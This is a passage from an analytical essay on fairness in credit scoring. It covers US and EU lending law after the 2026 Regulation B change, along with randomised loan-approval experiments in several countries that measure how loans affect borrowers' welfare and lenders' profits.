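| | Original model | Alternative |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approval rate, A / B | 90% / 70% | 30% / 30% |
| B's approval rate divided by A's | 0.78 | 1.00 |
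| Accuracy | 79.25% | 51.75% |
| Profit per applicant | 0.35 | 2.10 |
| Borrower welfare, A / B | 7.16 / 4.855 | 2.24 / 2.375 |

A search based on profit and approval rates would prefer the alternative, although it leaves both groups worse off. A search based on accuracy would reject it, but for a reason unrelated to the borrowers. It would also reject the more profitable rule discussed earlier, which approves only the top level in group A and leaves group B's welfare unchanged.

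Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas also point out that, in hindsight, someone can almost always construct a rule that is as accurate as the lender's on a fixed set of past applicants and treats the groups more equally. That rule may fail on new applicants. They conclude that the law cannot define a less discriminatory model by numbers alone, and that the legal standard must include whether a search was reasonable.

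### US and EU law

The legal reason for these searches has recently become weaker in the United States. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age (Mayer Brown, 2026). For decades, Regulation B, which implements the act, also recognized an "effects test". Under this test, a neutral policy could be unlawful if it had a much worse effect on a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less unequal means. Lawyers call this disparate impact, as opposed to disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

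On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that removed the effects test from Regulation B and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorize disparate impact claims. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the regulator had never taken that position in the act's nearly 50-year history. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

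The new rule took effect on July 21, 2026. Two advocacy groups and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, have challenged it in federal court but did not ask the judge to suspend it in the meantime. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the parties will exchange written arguments until January 12, 2027, and that lenders must follow the revised rule unless the court sets it aside.

The court has to decide what the act itself means. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) quotes a passage of the rule in which the bureau argues that the act lacks the wording about effects that supports such claims under other statutes. The bureau also acknowledges there that the Federal Reserve Board, which originally wrote Regulation B, relied on the act's legislative history to allow them. The plaintiffs maintain that the act permits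 these claims and that the bureau therefore had no power to abolish them.

Lenders still have some reasons to look for a less discriminatory model after the change. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. States also have their own laws. But a lender that makes only credit card or personal loans now faces less pressure from federal regulators to look for such a model.

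The European Union regulates the scoring system more directly. Annex III of its Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their training data for possible biases, arrange for human oversight and disclose accuracy levels. A lender that uses such a system for credit scoring must also assess its likely effects on people's fundamental rights.

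The act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The act does not prescribe a fairness metric or specify whether a lender may use different cut-offs for different groups. That depends on EU and national equality law, which prohibits discrimination by sex or ethnic origin in services such as credit.

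### Efficient rules that a lender may not use

Removing the effects test did not make group-specific cut-offs lawful. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still forbids US lenders from treating applicants differently because of their sex, for example by requiring a score of 80% from men and 75% from women. Meursault and colleagues note that fair-lending laws generally forbid favouring one class of borrowers even if lenders discriminated against that class in the past. A cut-off based on neighbourhood might also be unlawful, because regulators often treat location as a stand-in for race.

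Regulation B allows a lender, as an exception, to consider age in favour of applicants who are at least 62. The law also makes an exception for special purpose credit programmes, which serve people who would otherwise have difficulty getting credit. Since July 2026, for-profit lenders have been barred from basing these programmes on race, colour, national origin or sex. They may still use religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance, under stricter conditions. The rules for governments and non-profit organisations did not change.

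The law therefore bars for-profit lenders from using many of the efficient rules in Wilms and Heitz's theorem, which allows a separate cut-off for each group. Suppose groups A and B in the example were defined by race. With a default loss of 50, raising group B's welfare from 2.375 to 4.855 would cost the lender 1.60 per applicant with separate cut-offs, but 2.80 with a shared one. The shared cut-off costs more because the lender also makes loans to group A's middle level, which leaves group A better off than it would be with separate cut-offs.

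The law also rules out reversed cut-offs for one group and the lottery that refused some of group A's safest applicants to close the welfare gap. A lottery that gave everyone with the same score the same chance would not treat the groups differently. It would still be awkward, because US lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, and one of those reasons would be losing the draw.

Wilms and Heitz suggest using their Pareto front, the set of best possible combinations of performance and fairness, to judge whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. A lender or court would need only the distribution of repayment probabilities in each group to calculate the front, regardless of which algorithm the lender used, and could then see when further searching is pointless. But the front includes rules with separate cut-offs for each group, so a lender could fall well short of it even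 if no lawful rule did better.

The effect of requiring shared cut-offs depends on the planner's objective. In Gupta and colleagues' Home Credit calculations, shared cut-offs did far worse than separate ones under an egalitarian planner, but almost as well as possible under a Rawlsian one. Those calculations assumed that a default costs the lender almost nothing. The two-group example suggests that shared cut-offs could do much worse under a Rawlsian planner when defaults are expensive.

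A lender can still make several changes without applying a different standard to each group. It can choose a shared cut-off based on its effects on profit and borrower welfare instead of accuracy, change the size of its loans, or collect information, such as records of rent payments, that makes scores more precise for people with short credit histories.

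## Randomised loan approvals: what a loan does for the borrower

A lender that wants to set its cut-off partly by borrower welfare needs to know how loans affect borrowers, which repayment records don't show. In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2007) measured this by having a South African lender reconsider a random selection of the applicants it had refused. Six to twelve months later, those selected were more likely than the other refused applicants to have a job and less likely to have gone hungry, although more than a quarter of those who got a loan had not repaid it in full.

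### Repayment and benefit

A lender's repayment records do not show whether a loan helped the borrower. Suppose a woman borrows money to repair the car she drives to work, keeps her job for another six months, then falls ill and defaults. The lender records the loan as a failure, but she may still be better off than if she had lost the job at the start. A man who buys a television on credit and skips meals to pay for it may be worse off, even though he never misses a payment and the lender records the loan as a success.

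The benefit of approval is the difference between a person's life with the loan and without it:

benefit = Y(approved) − Y(refused)

Here Y is whatever the planner cares about, such as income, food or peace of mind. Nobody can observe Y both with and without the loan for the same person. Comparing borrowers with refused applicants doesn't isolate the loan's effect, because the lender chose the borrowers for being safer. Comparing repayers with defaulters doesn't either, because losing a job can cause both default and hardship.

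If a lender approves some applicants by lottery, the winners and losers are alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them estimates the loan's average benefit. Some losers will borrow elsewhere, so the estimate compares the loan with the applicants' other options, including other loans. Lenders usually hold such lotteries among marginal applicants, the people a small change in the cut-off would affect.

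### Second chances in South Africa

Over 3,000 people applied for a first loan at eight of the South African lender's branches between September and November 2004. Loan officers approved about 1,700, rejected 705 outright for reasons such as suspected fraud or very heavy debts, and classed 787 as marginal. The officers then received computer-generated instructions to approve 325 of the 787. They had financial reasons to avoid risky loans and followed these instructions only 53% of the time.

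Karlan and Zinman therefore compared everyone the program had selected with everyone it had not, whether or not they got a loan. Comparing borrowers with non-borrowers would have mixed the effect of the loan with the officers' judgement. Selection raised the chance of getting a loan by about 50 percentage points, so the effect of a loan is roughly twice the effect of selection. This estimate applies only to the kind of applicant an officer was willing to approve.

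The standard loan lasted four months at an annual rate of 200%. Someone who borrowed 1,000 rand paid back 1,470. The median loan was $127, or 40% of the median borrower's monthly income. A survey firm reached 626 of the 787 households.

| Outcome | Sample average | Effect of selection | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Applicant has a job | 80% | +10.8 points | 3.2 |
| Household went hungry in the past month | 14% | −5.8 points | 2.7 |
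| Household is above the poverty line | 61% | +7.4 points | 4.0 |
| Household's percentile in earnings | 45 | +5.0 | 2.6 |
| Mental health, in standard deviations | – | −0.15 | 0.08 |
| All 15 outcomes, in standard deviations | – | +0.07 | 0.03 |

The effects on jobs and hunger are more than twice their standard errors, while the effects on poverty and earnings are less certain. Everyone in the experiment had a job when they applied, so the loans seem to have helped people stay employed, perhaps by paying for transport.

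Mental health got worse, mostly because of stress, but a fault in the survey software left only about 250 answers to these questions. The overall measure weights all 15 outcomes equally, so a planner who cared more about stress than about jobs could reach a different conclusion from the same data.

Two years later, selected applicants were 7 percentage points more likely to have a credit score. Among people with a score, selection lowered it by an estimated 1.5 points, with a standard error of 5.2. These results show no sign of a debt trap, but the estimate is also compatible with the rise of about 5 points that would follow from the assumptions in Liu and colleagues' simulations.

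The lender also gained, because its officers had been turning down profitable loans. It made about $32 on each marginal loan after staff costs, even though only 71.5% of these loans were repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of the loans that officers had approved in the ordinary way.

The price of the loans explains much of this. The totals imply that the lender lost only about a quarter of the amount lent when a loan went bad and earned 47% when one was repaid. Before staff costs, it would have broken even at a repayment probability of about 35%, close to the 31% at which borrowers break even under the borrower values used so far. High interest brought the two cut-offs close together, at the borrowers' expense.

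### Very small loans in Nigeria and Malawi

Lenders in many African countries now offer small loans through mobile phones and use algorithms to decide who gets them. For *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022) worked with a Nigerian lender that approved half of 46,937 new applicants regardless of credit score and applied its usual cut-off to the other half. First loans averaged about $15 and were due after 28 days, at 15% to 22% interest a month.

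After about three months, the researchers surveyed 1,618 applicants. Among people the lender would otherwise have refused, automatic approval raised subjective well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the median to about the 61st percentile. Most of the improvement came from fewer symptoms of depression. Income, spending and the ability to cope with emergencies did not change significantly, and the researchers could rule out large effects in either direction. The version published in 2025, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit*, reports the same pattern.

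The effect on well-being is surprisingly large. It exceeds the average effect of cash transfers in an earlier review (about 0.11), although automatic approval increased borrowing by only $30 per person and the share of people who took out any loan by only 37 percentage points. If the loans alone were responsible, each additional borrower would have gained about 0.76 standard deviations, which is hard to believe. Knowing that they could borrow may have reassured people who didn't borrow. Offering larger loans made no difference.

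There are other reasons for caution. The survey sample includes fewer than 4% of the people in the experiment. Borrowers also still owed 46% of the money at the time of the survey, so some had benefited from the loan but not yet felt the cost of repaying it.

The evidence from Malawi is weaker because the lender did not approve anyone at random. *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson, 2023) compared about 4,000 customers just above and just below the credit score needed for a loan. This approximates random approval if the two groups are otherwise alike. The basic loan was worth $1.40 and cost 10% for 15 days. Customers just above the cut-off were 12 percentage points more likely to be satisfied with their finances, from a base of 55%, but a broader index of financial security did not change.

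The Malawian records also show how much a yes-or-no measure of repayment can hide. Borrowers repaid 38% of loans on time, 47% late, 4% only in part and 11% not at all. Late fees brought the cost of a loan to as much as 32.5%, so late payers were the lender's most profitable customers. In about a fifth of missed deadlines, the borrower already had the money in her account but hadn't transferred it. The borrower table counts her as a repayer, although she paid more than twice the normal fee for no extra benefit.

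Brailovskaya and colleagues gave a random group of customers a 15-minute automated phone lesson about the loan's terms. The lesson improved their knowledge, but slightly more of them then borrowed, and the share who had ever defaulted rose from 19.7% to 21.3%.

Blumenstock, Park and Robinson reviewed research on digital credit and reported that no study had found a statistically significant negative effect on borrowers. That is reassuring about the average borrower over a few months. But Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit* describes growing problems with debt stress, overcharging and aggressive debt collection, which may not show up in an average.

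### Choosing borrowers by profit in three countries

In South Africa, marginal loans benefited both borrower and lender on average. But a lender that can predict profits will choose the most profitable applicants, who may not be the ones with the most to gain. Athey, Fava and colleagues (2026), in *Profits and Social Impacts*, examined this with data from three experiments in which lenders had approved marginal applicants at random.

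The first was the South African experiment. In the second, near Manila, Karlan and Zinman followed 1,601 applicants for business loans averaging $225, at about 60% interest a year (*Microcredit in Theory and Practice*). In the third, a lender in Bosnia lent to poorer people it would normally have considered too risky.

Altiorem's *Profits and social impacts*, a summary of the study, sets out the method:

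1. Use repayment records to train a model that predicts the profit on each loan from what the lender knew about the applicant beforehand.
2. Calculate what the lender would have earned by lending only to the third of applicants with the highest predicted profit.
3. Compare this with a balanced policy, which lends to the most profitable third within each fifth of the income distribution.
4. Estimate how much a loan would raise each applicant's income, and see how the people chosen for profit would have fared.

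For example, with 300 applicants, the first policy might give 35 of its 100 loans to the richest fifth and 8 to the poorest. The balanced policy would give 20 to each.

The fourth step is the hardest, because the data contain a profit for every loan but never a benefit for any single person. Athey and colleagues used a method called the R-learner. It first predicts each applicant's later income, Y, from her characteristics, X, without regard to the loan. Call this prediction m(X), and let e(X) be her chance of approval. With W equal to 1 if the lender approved her and 0 if it did not, the method looks for the benefit function τ(X) that makes the following sum as small as possible:

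Σ [ (Y − m(X)) − (W − e(X)) · τ(X) ]²

Suppose two similar applicants each had a 50% chance of approval and a predicted income of 100. The one who got the loan earned 110, which is 10 more than predicted, and the one who did not earned 90, which is 10 less. Each result suggests a benefit of 20, since 10 = 0.5 × 20 and −10 = −0.5 × 20. In practice, incomes also vary for many other reasons, so the method needs many applicants to average out that variation.

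Predicting profit worked in two of the three countries.

| Lender | Gain in profit margin, most profitable third | Gain, balanced policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| South Africa | 7.4 points | 3.6 points |
| Philippines | 8.6 points | 5.5 points |
| Average of all three | 4.8 points | 2.5 points |

In Bosnia, the models could not reliably predict which applicants would be profitable. If the last row is a simple average, choosing borrowers by predicted profit would have lowered the lender's margin by about 1.6 points under either policy.

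Selecting the most profitable applicants would have shifted loans away from women, less educated people and people with lower incomes. About half of the South African profit gain, and nearly two thirds of the Philippine one, remained when the lender had to spread its loans evenly over the income distribution. That part came from choosing better among people with similar incomes, and the rest came from lending to richer people. The income rule does not limit the exclusion of women, so it may not protect them.

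It is still unknown whether choosing by profit also reduces borrowers' income. Altiorem gives estimated income increases of 18% in South Africa and 47% in the Philippines, with standard errors of 31% and 37%. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 43% fall to a 79% rise in South Africa, and from a 26% fall to a 120% rise in the Philippines. Both estimates are positive, which is weak evidence that profitable borrowers also benefit, but they are too imprecise to support a policy.

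The earlier South African results show why the precision is so poor. Selection raised household earnings by 5 percentile points on average. The estimates for men and women each have a standard error of about 4, so the difference between them has a standard error of 5.3. The survey could reliably detect a difference between the sexes only if it were more than 10 points, twice the average effect. Estimating differences across many characteristics at once requires even more data.

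If a lender makes a fixed number of loans, each person it excludes makes room for somebody else, who may gain just as much. Total welfare then falls only if the excluded applicants had more to gain than the people who replace them. A Rawlsian planner would object even if total welfare did not fall, because the loans move from poorer people to richer ones.

The limit of one third may overstate the conflict for a lender with plenty of money. The South African lender made a profit on the average marginal loan even among applicants with lower credit scores, so it had reason to lend to far more than a third of applicants. The findings of Athey and colleagues apply more directly to a lender short of funds, which has to choose among applicants.

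### Predicting who benefits

A lender with good estimates of profit and borrower benefit could approve applicants by a weighted sum of the two, as Rolf and colleagues proposed. *Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* (2023) tried this on the Nigerian data, using each applicant's credit score to predict the lender's profit and the loan's effect on well-being. Predicted profit rose with the score, while the clearest gains in well-being were among people with low scores. The paper estimates that giving up 0.1% of profit would raise average welfare by 11%, and giving up 1% would raise it by about 61%.

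The experiment can't support these numbers for applicants with high scores, because the lender approved them in both halves, leaving no comparable group without access to a loan. A small estimated effect of automatic approval on these applicants doesn't show that loans do little for them, since they would have been approved anyway. The evidence that purely profit-seeking loans bring no average gain in well-being is therefore weak. The prediction that some people just below the cut-off would gain from a loan that loses the lender money is more credible, because the lottery affected whether they were approved.

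Predicting who benefits worked better in an experiment in Egypt. *Big Loans to Small Businesses* (Bryan, Karlan and Osman, 2023) studied a lender that gave randomly chosen businesses larger loans than usual. The average effect on profits was small. But when the researchers used psychometric data to predict which businesses would benefit, those with the highest predictions increased their profits substantially, and those with the lowest made less than they would have with a smaller loan.

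According to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab, owners in the bottom quarter lost about as much as those in the top quarter gained, and they also reported worse mental health. The lender still made a profit on the loans overall, so its accounts would not have shown the harm.

The Egyptian result suggests that lenders may be able to predict who will benefit from a loan if they collect the right information, which ordinary application forms may not contain. This may not apply in Bosnia, where *Understanding the Distributional Aspects of Microcredit Expansions* (2020) found no evidence that the effects of a loan differed between borrowers. The effects may have been similar for everyone, or the available data may have been too limited to identify who benefited more.

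### Testing the borrower table

In the borrower table, approval benefits someone who repays by r = 11 and harms someone who defaults by d = 5. At the South African repayment rate of 71.5%, the average benefit would be 0.715 × 11 − 0.285 × 5 = 6.4. The trial also found a positive average effect, about 0.14 standard deviations per loan if the effect of selection is doubled. The table is consistent with this result, but the test is easy to pass because very different assumptions produce the same average.

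| Assumption | Effect on repayers | Effect on defaulters | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same proportions as the borrower table | +0.24 | −0.11 | +0.14 |
| Everyone gains equally | +0.14 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Defaulters gain most | +0.04 | +0.39 | +0.14 |
| Default is twice as bad as repayment is good | +0.97 | −1.93 | +0.14 |

The effects in the last row are implausibly large. But the true average could be as low as 0.02, which would also fit a gain of 0.2 for repayers and a loss of 0.4 for defaulters. The trial rules out only tables in which a default harms the borrower more than about two and a half times as much as a repaid loan helps. This means the borrower's break-even probability of repayment was below 71.5%.

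One version of the table fails. Hertweck and colleagues justify the small penalty for refusing a repayer by assuming that another bank will lend to her. She would then get nearly all the benefit of the first loan, about 9, so the first bank's approval is worth only 1 more to her. With r = 1 and d = 5, borrowers would break even at an 83% chance of repayment, and the average marginal loan in South Africa would have done harm.

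The trial found the opposite. Refused applicants were about as likely as selected ones to have borrowed from someone since applying, but they had fewer loans and were worse off. Other lenders only partly replaced the missing loan. The table's gap of 11 between approving and refusing a repayer therefore makes more sense for people with few alternatives than for the bank customers it describes.

More applicants would narrow the range of possible averages, but they would not fill in all four cells. Even if the lender approved everyone the program selected, researchers could see how repayers and defaulters fared separately only among approved applicants. Because selection was random, they would know that about the same share of refused applicants would have repaid, but not which ones, so they would see only an average for the whole refused group.

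With the table's values of −1 for refusing a repayer and 0 for refusing a defaulter, that average would be −0.7 at a repayment rate of 71.5%. It would also be −0.7 if the values were 0 for a repayer and −2.5 for a defaulter. A loan would then leave a defaulter only 2.5 worse off than a refusal would, and borrowers would break even at a 20% chance of repayment instead of 31%.

One way to fill the gap is to predict from application data which refused applicants would have repaid. This works if, among applicants with the same application data, those who would repay and those who would default fare equally well when refused. That assumption is doubtful because a person who knows her job is at risk may be more likely both to default and to suffer without a loan, even if the risk doesn't appear in her application.

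Researchers could instead assume that r and d are the same for everyone and compare groups with different repayment rates. If a loan were worth 7.8 on average in a group where 80% repay and 3 in a group where 50% repay, then r would have to be 11 and d 5. But in South Africa, the credit score barely predicted repayment among the marginal applicants. The lower-scoring half repaid more often, 75% against 68%, though this difference could easily be due to chance. The overall effect of selection was also nearly the same for low-scoring and high-scoring applicants.

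The Nigerian results cast some doubt on the assumption that r and d are the same for everybody, which implies that safer applicants gain more from a loan. Björkegren and colleagues found signs of larger gains among unemployed people and people with low credit scores, although the differences were not statistically significant. A small loan may be worth more to someone who has no savings and nobody to borrow from, even though these circumstances also make her a riskier borrower.

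### From phone loans to bank loans

The loans in the trials were much smaller and shorter than those in the benchmark data. The German loans ran for about 21 months on average, compared with four months in South Africa and 15 days in Malawi. Defaulting on a tiny loan also has milder consequences. The Nigerian lender charged no late fee and simply stopped lending to people who defaulted. The Malawian lender threatened to report defaulters to a credit bureau but had apparently not done so. Someone who defaults on a bank loan of several thousand euros could face court action and years of debt. The absence of measurable harm in the trials is therefore little reason to think that the −5 for a default on a bank loan is too severe.

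Approval may also benefit a bank customer in a rich country differently. She can often borrow elsewhere, which makes one bank's approval less valuable to her, but she pays far less interest than the South African borrowers, so she keeps more of the benefit. The follow-up periods of three months to about two years would also be too short for a car loan or a mortgage, whose borrower might not run into trouble until later.

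A bank could measure the effect of its own loans by approving a random share of applicants just below its cut-off, then following both the approved and the rejected applicants until well after the loans were due. This need not be as expensive as Monedo's random approvals in Spain. The South African lender randomised approvals only among marginal applicants and made money on those loans.
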